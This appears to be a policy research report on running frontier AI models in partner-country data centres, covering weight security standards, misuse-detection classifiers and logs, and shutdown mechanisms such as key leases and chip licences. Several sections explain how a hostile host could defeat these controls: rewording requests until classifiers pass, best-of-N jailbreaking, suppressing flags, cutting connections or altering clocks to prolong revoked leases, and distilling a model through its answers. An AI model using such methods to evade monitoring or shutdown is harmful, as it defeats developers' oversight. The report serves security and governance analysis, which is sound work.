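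The foundation recommends adapting the standards through overlays, which add or tighten requirements for a particular setting. It does not think the standards themselves are wrong. A site that only runs models would have the same gaps around weights and emissions. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a partner facility is competently managed but weak evidence that it could keep weights from a state.

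### The strictest current designs

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the American standards agency NIST. The overlay contains 43 controls in ten families. They chose measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, so that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

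RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft also known as SP 800-239, analyses threats and suggests remedies. It is much less strict than the other two and does not set out a complete design.

| | SL5 standard | RAND's secure inference data centre | NIST's draft SP 800-239 |
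|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Windowless, shielded rooms with alarms and double-door entrances | Purpose-built | Outside its scope |
| Hardware | Tamper-resistant AI chips in shielded racks | Strictly separated partitions; critical components with mathematical proofs | Hardware that verifies software at start-up; confidential computing |
| People | Five levels of vetting; two authorised people always present | Restricted physical access | Staff security outside its scope; human approval for critical actions |
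| Network | No outside connections; a cap on data leaving the machines that hold the weights | One-way links and limited connectivity | A monitored gateway, with rate limits at some high-security sites |

Under the SL5 standard, the weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a group of machines in one building that runs only tested and signed software. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect to each other, so staff have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. A wider network around the enclaves can join several sites, but its traffic must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers in case one has a flaw.

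All of this equipment must be in rooms that follow parts of ODNI's *ICD 705*, the American directive on facilities for highly sensitive intelligence. Racks that process the protected models must cut the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. Anyone below the highest vetting level, including a manufacturer's repair technician, needs a constant escort. The company must screen staff at the highest level again every 13 months.

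The standard's requirements for chips matter most for a partner facility, because they could work regardless of who guards it. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip itself to block the rest of the server from accessing its memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips, and detect physical tampering, perhaps erasing its secrets in response. The chip must also prevent an attacker from leaking data by combining individually harmless operations. Such chips would directly address the risk of a host opening the server, but current products, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, don't meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

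The standard is designed mainly for a developer whose models are beginning to automate its own research, and who cares more about that work than about serving customers. It forbids outside connections, so a ministry's employees would have to use terminals inside the protected network and could not send prompts from their ordinary offices.

RAND's design is closer to what a partner needs, since it is built to answer requests. It divides the system into strict partitions joined by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. An attacker who sends malicious code through an incoming diode gets no reply by the same route. But answers still have to leave by another route, and a diode can pass a piece of the weights as easily as an answer. The design therefore also relies on formally verified protocols between the partitions, which engineers have mathematically proved to follow their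 specifications. Such proofs are easier for small, simple systems, so RAND keeps features to a minimum.

Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides for a safety-engineering conference in March. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young first listed the losses that a data centre must prevent, then removed every function it could do without. They ended up with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. In their view, adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If they are right, a customer's existing building full of standard cloud machines is a poor starting point for SL5.

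RAND says developers could build its facility today with proven technology, which seems more optimistic than Thiergart and colleagues' target. This is partly because RAND's design does not have to support training or research. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as next steps, so its claim is still untested.

NIST's draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, is more relevant to how commercial data centres work now. They divide a centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. Requests enter through a gateway in the access zone, where the operator can log prompts and answers and look for suspicious patterns. They point out that operators need protection too, because their tenants may attack them. They recommend checking every request, even those from inside the network, and using confidential computing.

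The draft leaves the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate project. A host could adopt most of the draft's recommendations without giving up any control over the site, so they are easy to apply abroad but of little use against the host.

### Who would guard and inspect a site abroad?

An SL5 site relies on people who respond when an alarm goes off. The intelligence rules behind the standard allow them five minutes to respond if sensitive material is in the open and 15 minutes if it is locked away. In a partner country, those people would probably be the host's guards or police, so if the host were stealing the weights, the alarm would go to people who work for it.

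The developer could post its own guards, but they could not hold off a state. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of the machines. RAND's access restrictions would reduce how many staff the host could bribe or threaten, but would also leave fewer witnesses if the host entered by force.

Inspection is just as difficult. Under the SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that provides meaningful assurance. At a partner site, the developer would want an inspector who is independent of both the host and the operator and has the right to arrive unannounced and open the racks.

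The host would also have good reasons to want to inspect the site. Fire and labour inspectors normally have a right to enter workplaces, and a ministry might want to check foreign equipment in its building for listening devices. An escort could make sure that these inspectors do not fit an interposer, but could not refuse entry to the police. Staffing raises a similar difficulty, because Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to vet non-American citizens to an equivalent standard.

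### Construction, spare parts and the embassy comparison

The SL5 standard borrows building rules that American officials also apply in embassies. Under ICD 705, secure rooms under an American ambassador's authority must also meet the State Department's overseas security standards. The companion standard ICS 705-1 requires special technicians to watch construction outside the United States unless the contractors have security clearances.

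*Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, an industry account from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME), describes how this works. A SCIF is a secure room of this kind. The technicians are American citizens with top-secret clearances and construction experience. Cleared American guards often control entry to overseas sites. Staff inspect or approve every item, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers", before anyone installs it, and they keep the items in locked storage. SAME's *Concept to Clearance* (2026) adds secure shipping and coordination with the host country.

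The new American embassy in Moscow shows why they take so much trouble. The United States let Soviet crews make building materials off-site without supervision. According to the diplomatic history organisation ADST, the resulting surveillance system was so complex that American investigators could never find all of it. The building stood half-finished for years. A senior Soviet official, Vadim Bakatin, eventually gave the Americans information about the bugs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*, the American ambassador replied that people would assume Bakatin had kept a quarter of them back. The Americans did the same as hosts, putting microphones in the bricks of the new Soviet embassy in Washington.

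A partner data centre has one advantage over an embassy. In an AI Factory, AWS rather than the host supplies the most sensitive equipment. But the developer may not have had anyone watching the building's construction, and IAPS warns that attackers can hide devices in cables, cooling and power systems before installation. The host's police also may not enter an embassy without permission, a legal protection that a commercial data centre normally lacks.

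Supervision would have to continue for as long as the site operates, because parts fail and need replacing. The host controls customs and could delay the replacements or tamper with them. The SL5 standard calls for repeated inspections of critical hardware, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. A developer could also keep a sealed stock of spare parts on site, but someone would have to guard it.

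Even an honest host may depend on a third country for spare parts. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, China makes most of the world's critical data-centre components, such as generators and transformers, and could delay replacements after an attack. An operator under pressure to restore service might then accept parts it would normally reject.

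The surest way to apply all these measures abroad would be to build something like an embassy or a military base, with guards and builders from the developer's home country. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the American government own full-scale SL5 centres, with the Department of Defense responsible for physical security, and expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars. It does not propose building them abroad. Few countries would regard AI as sovereign if it sat in a compound owned and guarded by a foreign government, and a host that accepted such a compound could still surround it or cut off its electricity.

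### What the host would give up

RAND says developers can use such facilities less widely because its design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Many buyers want a model that can search the web and work inside their other software, but with limited connectivity it could not do so freely. Comer and Young's design also runs intermittently and tolerates delays. That might suit an intelligence analyst who submits a batch of documents, but not a bank's customer-service line.

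Fixed software protects the weights because nobody can install a harmful update, but it also delays useful updates. A host would wait longer for new models, and a newly discovered flaw might remain until someone replaced the equipment. This is a serious weakness at a partner facility, where the host could use that time to study the flaw.

Restricted physical access would prevent the host's engineers from making routine repairs. The host would have to accept longer breakdowns or wait for visitors the developer trusts. A sealed building would also provide little of the local employment and expertise that a state may want from its AI programme.

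These drawbacks may be acceptable if a developer sends only the weights and the software needed to run them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that weights are easier to confine than the techniques behind them, which also exist in documents, conversations and employees' memories. The developer can keep most of that knowledge at home, although someone who obtained the weights could infer some of the techniques from them.

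### Does any partner facility meet SL4 or SL5?

There seems to be no public evidence that any partner facility meets either level, and it is very unlikely that any meets SL5. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. RAND has since published a plan but has not presented a working site. The SL5 standard is still a draft and gives no figure for its limit on outgoing data.

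The existence of an SL4 facility is harder to rule out, since a defence ministry might keep one secret. Amazon says AWS meets Anthropic's requirements, but that does not settle whether any facility meets SL4.

An independent assessor would also struggle to find an agreed test. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres still lack established security standards. At a NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026), RAND presented a standard for SL3, and the SL5 task force presented a version of ICD 705 for AI data centres.

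Nevo recommends starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. He also wants American agencies to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, using physical break-ins, unknown software flaws and the credentials of a corrupt employee. No such test of a partner facility is publicly known, and a fair one would also have to give the attackers the host's access to the building.

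## Can the developer still detect misuse?

A facility could meet SL5 and still leave the developer with no idea what people use the model for. Secrecy and monitoring can conflict, because logs and alerts need a route out of the building. AWS says that neither it nor Anthropic can read prompts in an AI Factory. Automatic checks can still run there, but the developer loses most of its ability to investigate what they find. If the host itself misuses the model, the developer may never find out.

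### How detection works on a developer's own service

When a developer runs its own service, it uses classifiers, which are models trained to recognise forbidden content, to check both requests and answers. Classifiers can block an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI runs them on text, images and audio in real time and combines them with human review (OpenAI, 2025).

Checking requests one at a time misses attackers who spread their work over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through. An espionage campaign may also look like a series of ordinary programming questions until someone reviews them together.

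Developers therefore store the traffic temporarily. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, which can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Since June, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for business customers whose data was not previously stored. It expected the change to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

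Software can then search the stored traffic for patterns across sessions and accounts. Accounts that share a payment card, a network address or an unusual way of phrasing prompts may belong to one attacker, and the developer can ban them together. If the software flags something serious, a person may read it. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged traffic, and they cannot alter the log that records each time they do.

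The developer may also report misuse to the police. OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number (Rijo, 2026). At a partner site, a referral to the local police would go to the host.

### What survives when prompts stay on site

Blocking classifiers are the easiest part of misuse detection to move into the partner's facility. They can run inside the TEE, where the prompts are already readable. If the classifier is part of the program that the hardware attests to, the developer can withhold the decryption key from any version that lacks the classifier, so the host cannot simply delete it.

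Patterns of misuse over time are harder to detect. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), notes that a system cannot detect behaviour across time unless it keeps some record of past activity. An enclave without permanent storage would have to keep its encrypted records on the host's disks. The host could not read them, but it could delete them or restore an older copy, which would reset any count of suspicious attempts. A developer could keep the count on its own server abroad, but only if the site has a connection.

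Hosting a model in a partner's facility weakens account linking and human review the most. The host knows who its users are, but the developer may see only one customer, for example if a ministry sends thousands of employees' requests through a single account.

It is hard to tell which of these steps Anthropic keeps in an AI Factory. KIberblick reports that customers can run Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models there, and that access to the more capable Fable models depends on the country. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets special rules for Fable wherever it is offered, including at least 30 days of data storage and automated review by default. When a customer uses Fable through Bedrock, the stored data stays with AWS.

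AI Factories also use Bedrock, so the same rules should apply to Fable there, perhaps with the logs kept in the customer's building. But Anthropic's list of platforms, which predates the launch, does not include AI Factories, and there seems to be no public account of who would review the logs or receive the flags. The storage rule does not cover Opus, Sonnet or Haiku.

Amazon's promises leave some room for monitoring. Amazon says Bedrock supports zero operator access "during inference", which might not cover logs stored afterwards. Since Amazon rules out access by model providers, any reviewer would more likely work for AWS or the customer than for Anthropic. Real-time classifiers probably run on Bedrock too. This is an inference from Anthropic's policy elsewhere, which applies them even to Fable customers it temporarily exempts from storage.

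### Leaving the logs with the customer

Both companies are introducing systems that look for patterns of misuse without showing prompts to the developer's staff. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's version, which lets the customer keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons. It sends flags straight to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

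OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives the developer slightly more information. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the customer, who may choose to share the prompts in an appeal.

Either system could catch a rogue bank employee or a thief using the bank's password, because the bank wants to know about such misuse. If a ministry's leadership ordered the misuse, Anthropic's flags would go to the people responsible. OpenAI would learn that something had happened, but it would have to accept the ministry's explanation or act on a category and a severity score.

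OpenAI's terms for regional services already limit what the company can see. Customers who want their data stored outside the United States generally have to use a setting that excludes their prompts and answers from the ordinary abuse logs. Those who choose the United Arab Emirates also need additional approval from OpenAI. Customers with these settings are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

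OpenAI may restore storage and human review to investigate a severe risk, but only after notifying the customer in writing. This notice is fair to an honest customer, but it would also alert anyone there who was misusing the model. Even for customers excluded from storage and human review, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material and reviews them manually, because American law requires it to report such material. A customer can therefore accept that some flagged content will leave its control, at least when the category is narrow and the law requires it.

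### The options and what they reveal

A developer and a host could agree on any of several arrangements, or combine them.

| Option | What the developer learns | How a hostile host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking classifiers inside the enclave | Nothing, unless the enclave also sends reports | Rephrase a request until it passes |
| Aggregate statistics, such as daily flags by category | That misuse may have risen, but not who did what | Split the work into harmless-looking requests, or hold back the reports |
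| Flagged excerpts sent abroad | The text of the flagged requests, which may be highly sensitive | Cut the connection |
| Review by cleared local staff | Whatever the reviewers choose or dare to report | Order them to dismiss the flags |
| Audit by a third party | The auditor's findings, often months later | Limit the visit, or delete records before it |

Even summary statistics can reveal secrets. If the number of times a defence ministry's use was flagged for hacking rose tenfold in a week, the developer might guess that an operation was under way, and so might any agency able to demand the figures. Rounding the numbers and sending them a month late would protect the ministry better, but would also delay any response to real misuse.

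An auditor who reads a random sample of prompts will rarely find misuse. If one request in 100,000 is misuse, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing a case. A better audit would submit known forbidden requests through an ordinary account and check that the classifier blocks them and that the right people receive the flags. This would test the system without exposing anyone's prompts, although a host that recognised the auditor's account could let those flags through and suppress others.

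Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a similar problem between governments. They think monitoring inference is difficult because the monitor has to know about every running copy of the model. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitor it closely. This is harder at a partner site because the host owns the building and is also the party being monitored. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and these need no access to prompts. As with theft of the weights, though, an employee who reported misuse by a state would need protection from that state.

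### Why somebody has to read the flags

Suppose a site handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100, or 1 in 100,000, are misuse. A classifier that detects 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests would produce 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be genuine, and reviewers who spent two minutes on each would need about 42 eight-hour shifts to review a single day's flags.

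If a second, slower classifier discarded 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true flags, 81 true and about 100 false flags would remain, which one person could read in a day. But the reviewer would need the surrounding conversation to tell a criminal from a security team testing its own network. At a site that keeps its prompts private, the reviewer therefore has to work for the host or have the host's permission.

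Counting flags by account can find some abusers without anyone reading a prompt. Suppose the 10 million requests come evenly from 10,000 accounts. An ordinary account would get about one false flag a day. If five accounts sent 20 harmful requests each, each of the five would get around 18 true flags. If false flags were independent, an ordinary account would almost never reach ten, so the five would stand out.

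In practice, false alarms cluster, because a hospital's virology laboratory or a bank's security team will set off the same classifier every day. An abuser can also spread 100 harmful requests over 100 accounts, so that each account looks much like an ordinary one. Finding the abuser requires linking the accounts, and the host holds most of the information needed to do that.

A developer should therefore be slow to punish a customer based on the number of flags alone. But a host that controls the review can dismiss almost any number of flags as false alarms, and it will be right about any given flag 99% of the time.

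### Classifiers that go out of date

Classifiers also need frequent updates because people keep finding new ways around them. A developer can install a fix for every user of its own service at once, but somebody has to carry each update into an air-gapped site. If that happens every 90 days, a new workaround will keep working there for an average of 45 days after the developer has a fix.

The developer would also learn less from the site. On a central service, attempted attacks on one customer help the developer protect the others, but it would not learn of an attack invented inside an air-gapped building unless the host reported it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of such designs.

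Each update changes the enclave program or the files it loads. Both sides need to approve the new version, and a host that dislikes a stricter classifier can delay the update by asking for more time to inspect the code. The developer could set an expiry date, after which the old version no longer receives a key, but would then have to cut off hospitals and ministries that missed an update for innocent reasons, or make exceptions that a hostile host could exploit.

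The air gap rules out some misuse, because a model with no outside connection cannot itself break into a foreign company's computers. It can still help write the software for an attack that people launch from elsewhere, or sort through intercepted messages that officials bring in on a disk.

### When the customer is the abuser

A supplier may discover little on its own about a state customer, as Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli military unit show. In May 2025, Microsoft said that its own reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They relied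 on leaked documents and on sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

After the report, Microsoft opened another review. Brad Smith, its president, told staff in September that Microsoft had not looked at the military's content because of its privacy commitments to customers. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records instead, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

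Microsoft then disabled some storage and AI subscriptions used by the unit but left other services in place, including its cybersecurity work for Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, soon after the first article, so disabling the subscriptions did not recover or destroy the data.

Microsoft acted without reading anything the customer had stored, which suggests that billing and usage records can be enough to detect misuse once somebody knows what to look for. But journalists had to tell Microsoft what to look for, and the data was in its own data centres. Anthropic would have less evidence in an AI Factory, where the storage is in the customer's building and AWS keeps the operating records. A developer could detect more by writing a right to those records into its contract with the operator.

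Classifiers might not have caught this kind of surveillance either. An officer might ask a model to translate a phone call and list the people mentioned, but a journalist or a police detective with a warrant could make the same request. Whether it is abuse depends on whose call it is and how the officer got it, which the prompt may not reveal. A developer worried about such use would have to decide before deployment whether to supply an intelligence service at all.

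### What central monitoring catches

Developers have had more success where they could read the traffic. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, The Record reported. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America. The Iranian operators used seven false journalist identities to publish or republish nearly 100 articles. OpenAI could hardly have connected the accounts to these activities from alert categories and severity scores alone.

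Central monitoring has also exposed attempts at distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs and so acquires some of its abilities without stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, other information about the requests, and unusual patterns in the prompts.

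A host already has a legitimate account, so it would not need fraudulent ones. At 10 million requests a day, the site in the earlier example would take less than two days to handle as many exchanges as all three campaigns combined. The answers would leave by the normal route, so a limit on outgoing data that allowed ordinary use would not stop them. A classifier in the enclave could screen for prompts designed to produce training material, and the operator could question a sudden rise in volume. But the customer has paid for the machines, and a host that spread its copying over a year could make it look like routine use.

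The copy would be worse than stolen weights. The host would still need a model of its own to train and the computing power to train it, and the copy would lack abilities the host did not think to ask about. But a developer that protects its weights perfectly at a partner site may still lose part of their value through the model's answers, and private prompts make that loss hard to detect.

### The host's reasons for keeping its prompts private

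Governments and companies have good reasons to refuse monitoring by a foreign firm. A ministry's prompts can reveal its negotiating position or the weaknesses of its own networks. The requests that a classifier flags are often the most sensitive, such as a power grid security team's questions about hacking. American courts can demand flagged excerpts from the developer once the excerpts reach a server in the United States. But KIberblick notes that it is unclear how far American law applies to a site whose contents AWS says it cannot access.

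Large American companies share foreign states' concern. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that some are limiting how they use these models. Anthropic's customers in regulated industries told it that rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so any human reviewer had to be one of their own people. A central store of flagged prompts would also attract spies, as Twitter's account records did.

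These arguments are strong for a bank and most public services. They are weaker for a security service that wants a highly capable model and refuses any outside check, because the people misuse could harm have no say in the contract. For such a customer, I expect meaningful detection to require at least category-level alerts to the developer and independent reviewers who can read the flagged text on site.

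A host may also want to set some of the rules. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI has been working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. The companies were still settling the details in February. They expected the model to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and possibly to have content restrictions. A person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the model would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI would still offer the global version in the country. Where Emirati law prohibited an answer, OpenAI planned to tell users that the law was the reason.

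Adapting a model to a dialect raises few problems, and every country has some laws on speech, but combining political rules with misuse detection is dangerous. If the same system flagged both requests for malware and criticism of the ruling family, and cleared local staff reviewed both, the developer would be giving the security services a list of critics and their prompts.

A developer can reduce that risk by keeping the two functions separate. The enclave could decline a request that local law forbids, tell the user why and keep no record, while still sending flags for cyber or biological weapons to reviewers. The host could still collect prompts on users' computers before they reach the enclave. But the developer would not be collecting them, and it could check in the published source code that a request about politics creates no flag.

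## Can the developer shut the model down?

A developer that finds misuse at a partner site will usually want to shut the model down there. "Shutdown" can mean four different actions, and each requires help from different parties.

| Act | What it stops | Whose cooperation the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | New requests from that customer or user | Whoever runs the login system, usually the operator or the host |
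| Refusing the decryption key | The model's next start | Nobody at the site if the developer runs the KMS; the cloud provider if the key is in its service |
| Stopping running machines | The model, at once | The operator, through the control plane, or the host, by cutting the power |
| Making a stolen copy useless | An encrypted copy, once no key to it exists; nothing stops a readable one | Everyone who holds the key |

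In an AWS AI Factory, AWS would have to close the account or stop the machines. The only step Anthropic might be able to take alone is refusing to release the key, if it holds the key. A refusal would not immediately affect a running model, because the key and the weights are already in the enclave's memory. A server that never restarts could keep answering requests for months.

### How a key lease works

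A key lease is a permission to decrypt and run the weights that lapses unless the developer renews it. The model stops when renewals stop, so the developer does not have to get a command past the host. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose the same principle for chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded machine without a connection. A lease for a partner site could work like this:

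1. The enclave program attests as usual and receives the data key, together with a signed lease that names the machine and sets an expiry time.
2. Before the lease expires, the program asks for a new one, sending a fresh attestation and a new random number.
3. The developer's server checks that the program is still on the approved list and that the customer is still entitled to the model. It then signs a new lease.
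4. If no reply arrives by the expiry time, the program carries on for a fixed allowance, since the cause may be a broken cable.
5. When the allowance runs out, the program erases the key and the weights from its memory and stops.

The encrypted file stays on the host's disks, so the developer can restore the service later by releasing the key again.

Suppose the lease lasts 24 hours and the allowance for network faults is 72 hours. A site renews at noon on Monday, and a minute later the developer decides to revoke its permission. If the host lets the refusal through, the model stops at the next renewal. But a hostile host can cut the connection, which the program cannot distinguish from a network fault. The lease then expires at noon on Tuesday and the allowance at noon on Friday, so the site can keep running for up to 96 hours. At 10 million requests a day, it could answer about 40 million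 requests after the revocation.

The program also needs a clock that the host cannot alter. An ordinary server gets the time from its operating system or the network, and the host may control both. If the host set the clock back by a day every day, the lease would never expire. The program could instead use a timer inside the processor and accept the date only from messages signed by the developer.

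A careful design would limit both how long a lease lasts and how many requests it allows. If it limited only requests, the host could extend the lease by using the model less. For example, a lease for 10 million requests, enough for one normal day, would last 100 days if the host sent only 100,000 important requests a day.

Finally, the enclave has to be intact, because the lease is only a rule that the enclave program follows. A host that has read the weights from memory, or obtained the key with a forged attestation, can run the model in a program without that rule. A lease therefore gives the developer power only over a host that cannot read the weights.

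### The price of a short lease

With a short lease, a revoked site stops quickly, but an outage at the developer can also stop the host's services. The table assumes a site renews halfway through each lease.

| Lease and allowance | Longest run after revocation | Shortest outage that could stop an honest site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, no allowance | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours, no allowance | 24 hours | 12 hours |
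| 24 hours, 72-hour allowance | 96 hours | 84 hours |
| 30 days, no allowance | 30 days | 15 days |

Renewing more often lets the site tolerate longer outages without delaying a shutdown. If the site in the worked example renewed every hour, it would keep running through any outage shorter than 95 hours, and a revoked site would still stop within 96. But no schedule can combine a fast stop with a long tolerance for outages. Four days is a long time to wait for a shutdown if the model is helping someone build a biological weapon, while a hospital could hardly accept a service that fails after a 30-minute outage.

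Air-gapped sites would need longer leases. Petrie suggests that when a network fails, people could carry the requests and signed replies on storage devices. But if a courier visits once a month, a revoked site might keep running for a month.

Leases also make the developer's signing key a target. Anyone who stole it could renew a site's lease indefinitely, and anyone who destroyed every copy could eventually stop every site. For chip licences, Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several countries or regions, and using different keys for different batches of chips. A developer could likewise use a separate key for each partner site, so that a stolen key would affect only one site.

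### Licences that the chip enforces

Some researchers want to build the check into the chip so that it would not depend on an enclave program. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work like temporary passwords. Each licence unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down until its operator gets a new one.

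Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks on each chip. A block generates a random number, and whoever authorises the chip's use signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its usage allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as addition or routing data. The design needs no clock. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the host gains nothing by restarting it. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

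The design fits a partner site only loosely. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without permission, and treats stopping a state with physical access as a more ambitious goal. A host that has stolen one model may need only a handful of chips to run it, and could move readable weights to chips that have no security blocks. The licence also applies to the whole chip, so a developer that used it to shut down one model would stop every other model on that chip. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a licence that specifies the model, a computing budget and dates. That would suit a developer better, although the chip would need a reliable way to recognise the model.

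No maker of AI chips seems to sell one with a kill switch. The 2024 paper *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* suggested that a firmware update could enable licensing on some existing chips within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches and fears that such features would make foreign customers trust it less, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

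American lawmakers have concentrated on finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congress was considering the Act in November for the annual defence bill. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the Act, quotes a clause under which it does not require a kill switch. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a critical analysis, points out that the Act would order officials to assess whether further mechanisms are needed, possibly including a kill switch. A location check might reveal that a server had left a partner site, but it would not shut the server down.

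### The June 2026 suspension

The largest known shutdown of a frontier model followed a US government order. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

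Anthropic also had to ask AWS to revoke access in all its regions. AWS announced the revocation about four hours after the letter arrived, according to the outage tracker Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). A developer can therefore shut a model down quickly if the company running the machines cooperates. Anthropic would probably have to make the same request to stop Claude in an AI Factory.

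The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. The department's action was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

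The order covered exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. AWS (2026) had offered Fable 5 from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm, so a copy of the weights was probably in Sweden. Users there also lost access, but there seems to be no public account of whether anyone removed the copy. Claude was not available on customers' own premises until December, so nobody has yet seen how such an order would work at a partner site.

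The American government would have a stronger legal case for intervening at a partner site than it had in June, because the developer would have sent the weights abroad rather than only answering foreign prompts. Mayer Brown notes that in three published opinions, the department had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority plausible and the facts murky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to say that answering a prompt releases the model's technology, but thinks that giving someone the weights probably does.

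The effects reached close allies. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Parts of America's National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5, although Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites a source who said the agency might still have access to earlier versions.

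On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. A host therefore has to plan for a US decision that comes without warning and that its supplier cannot refuse.

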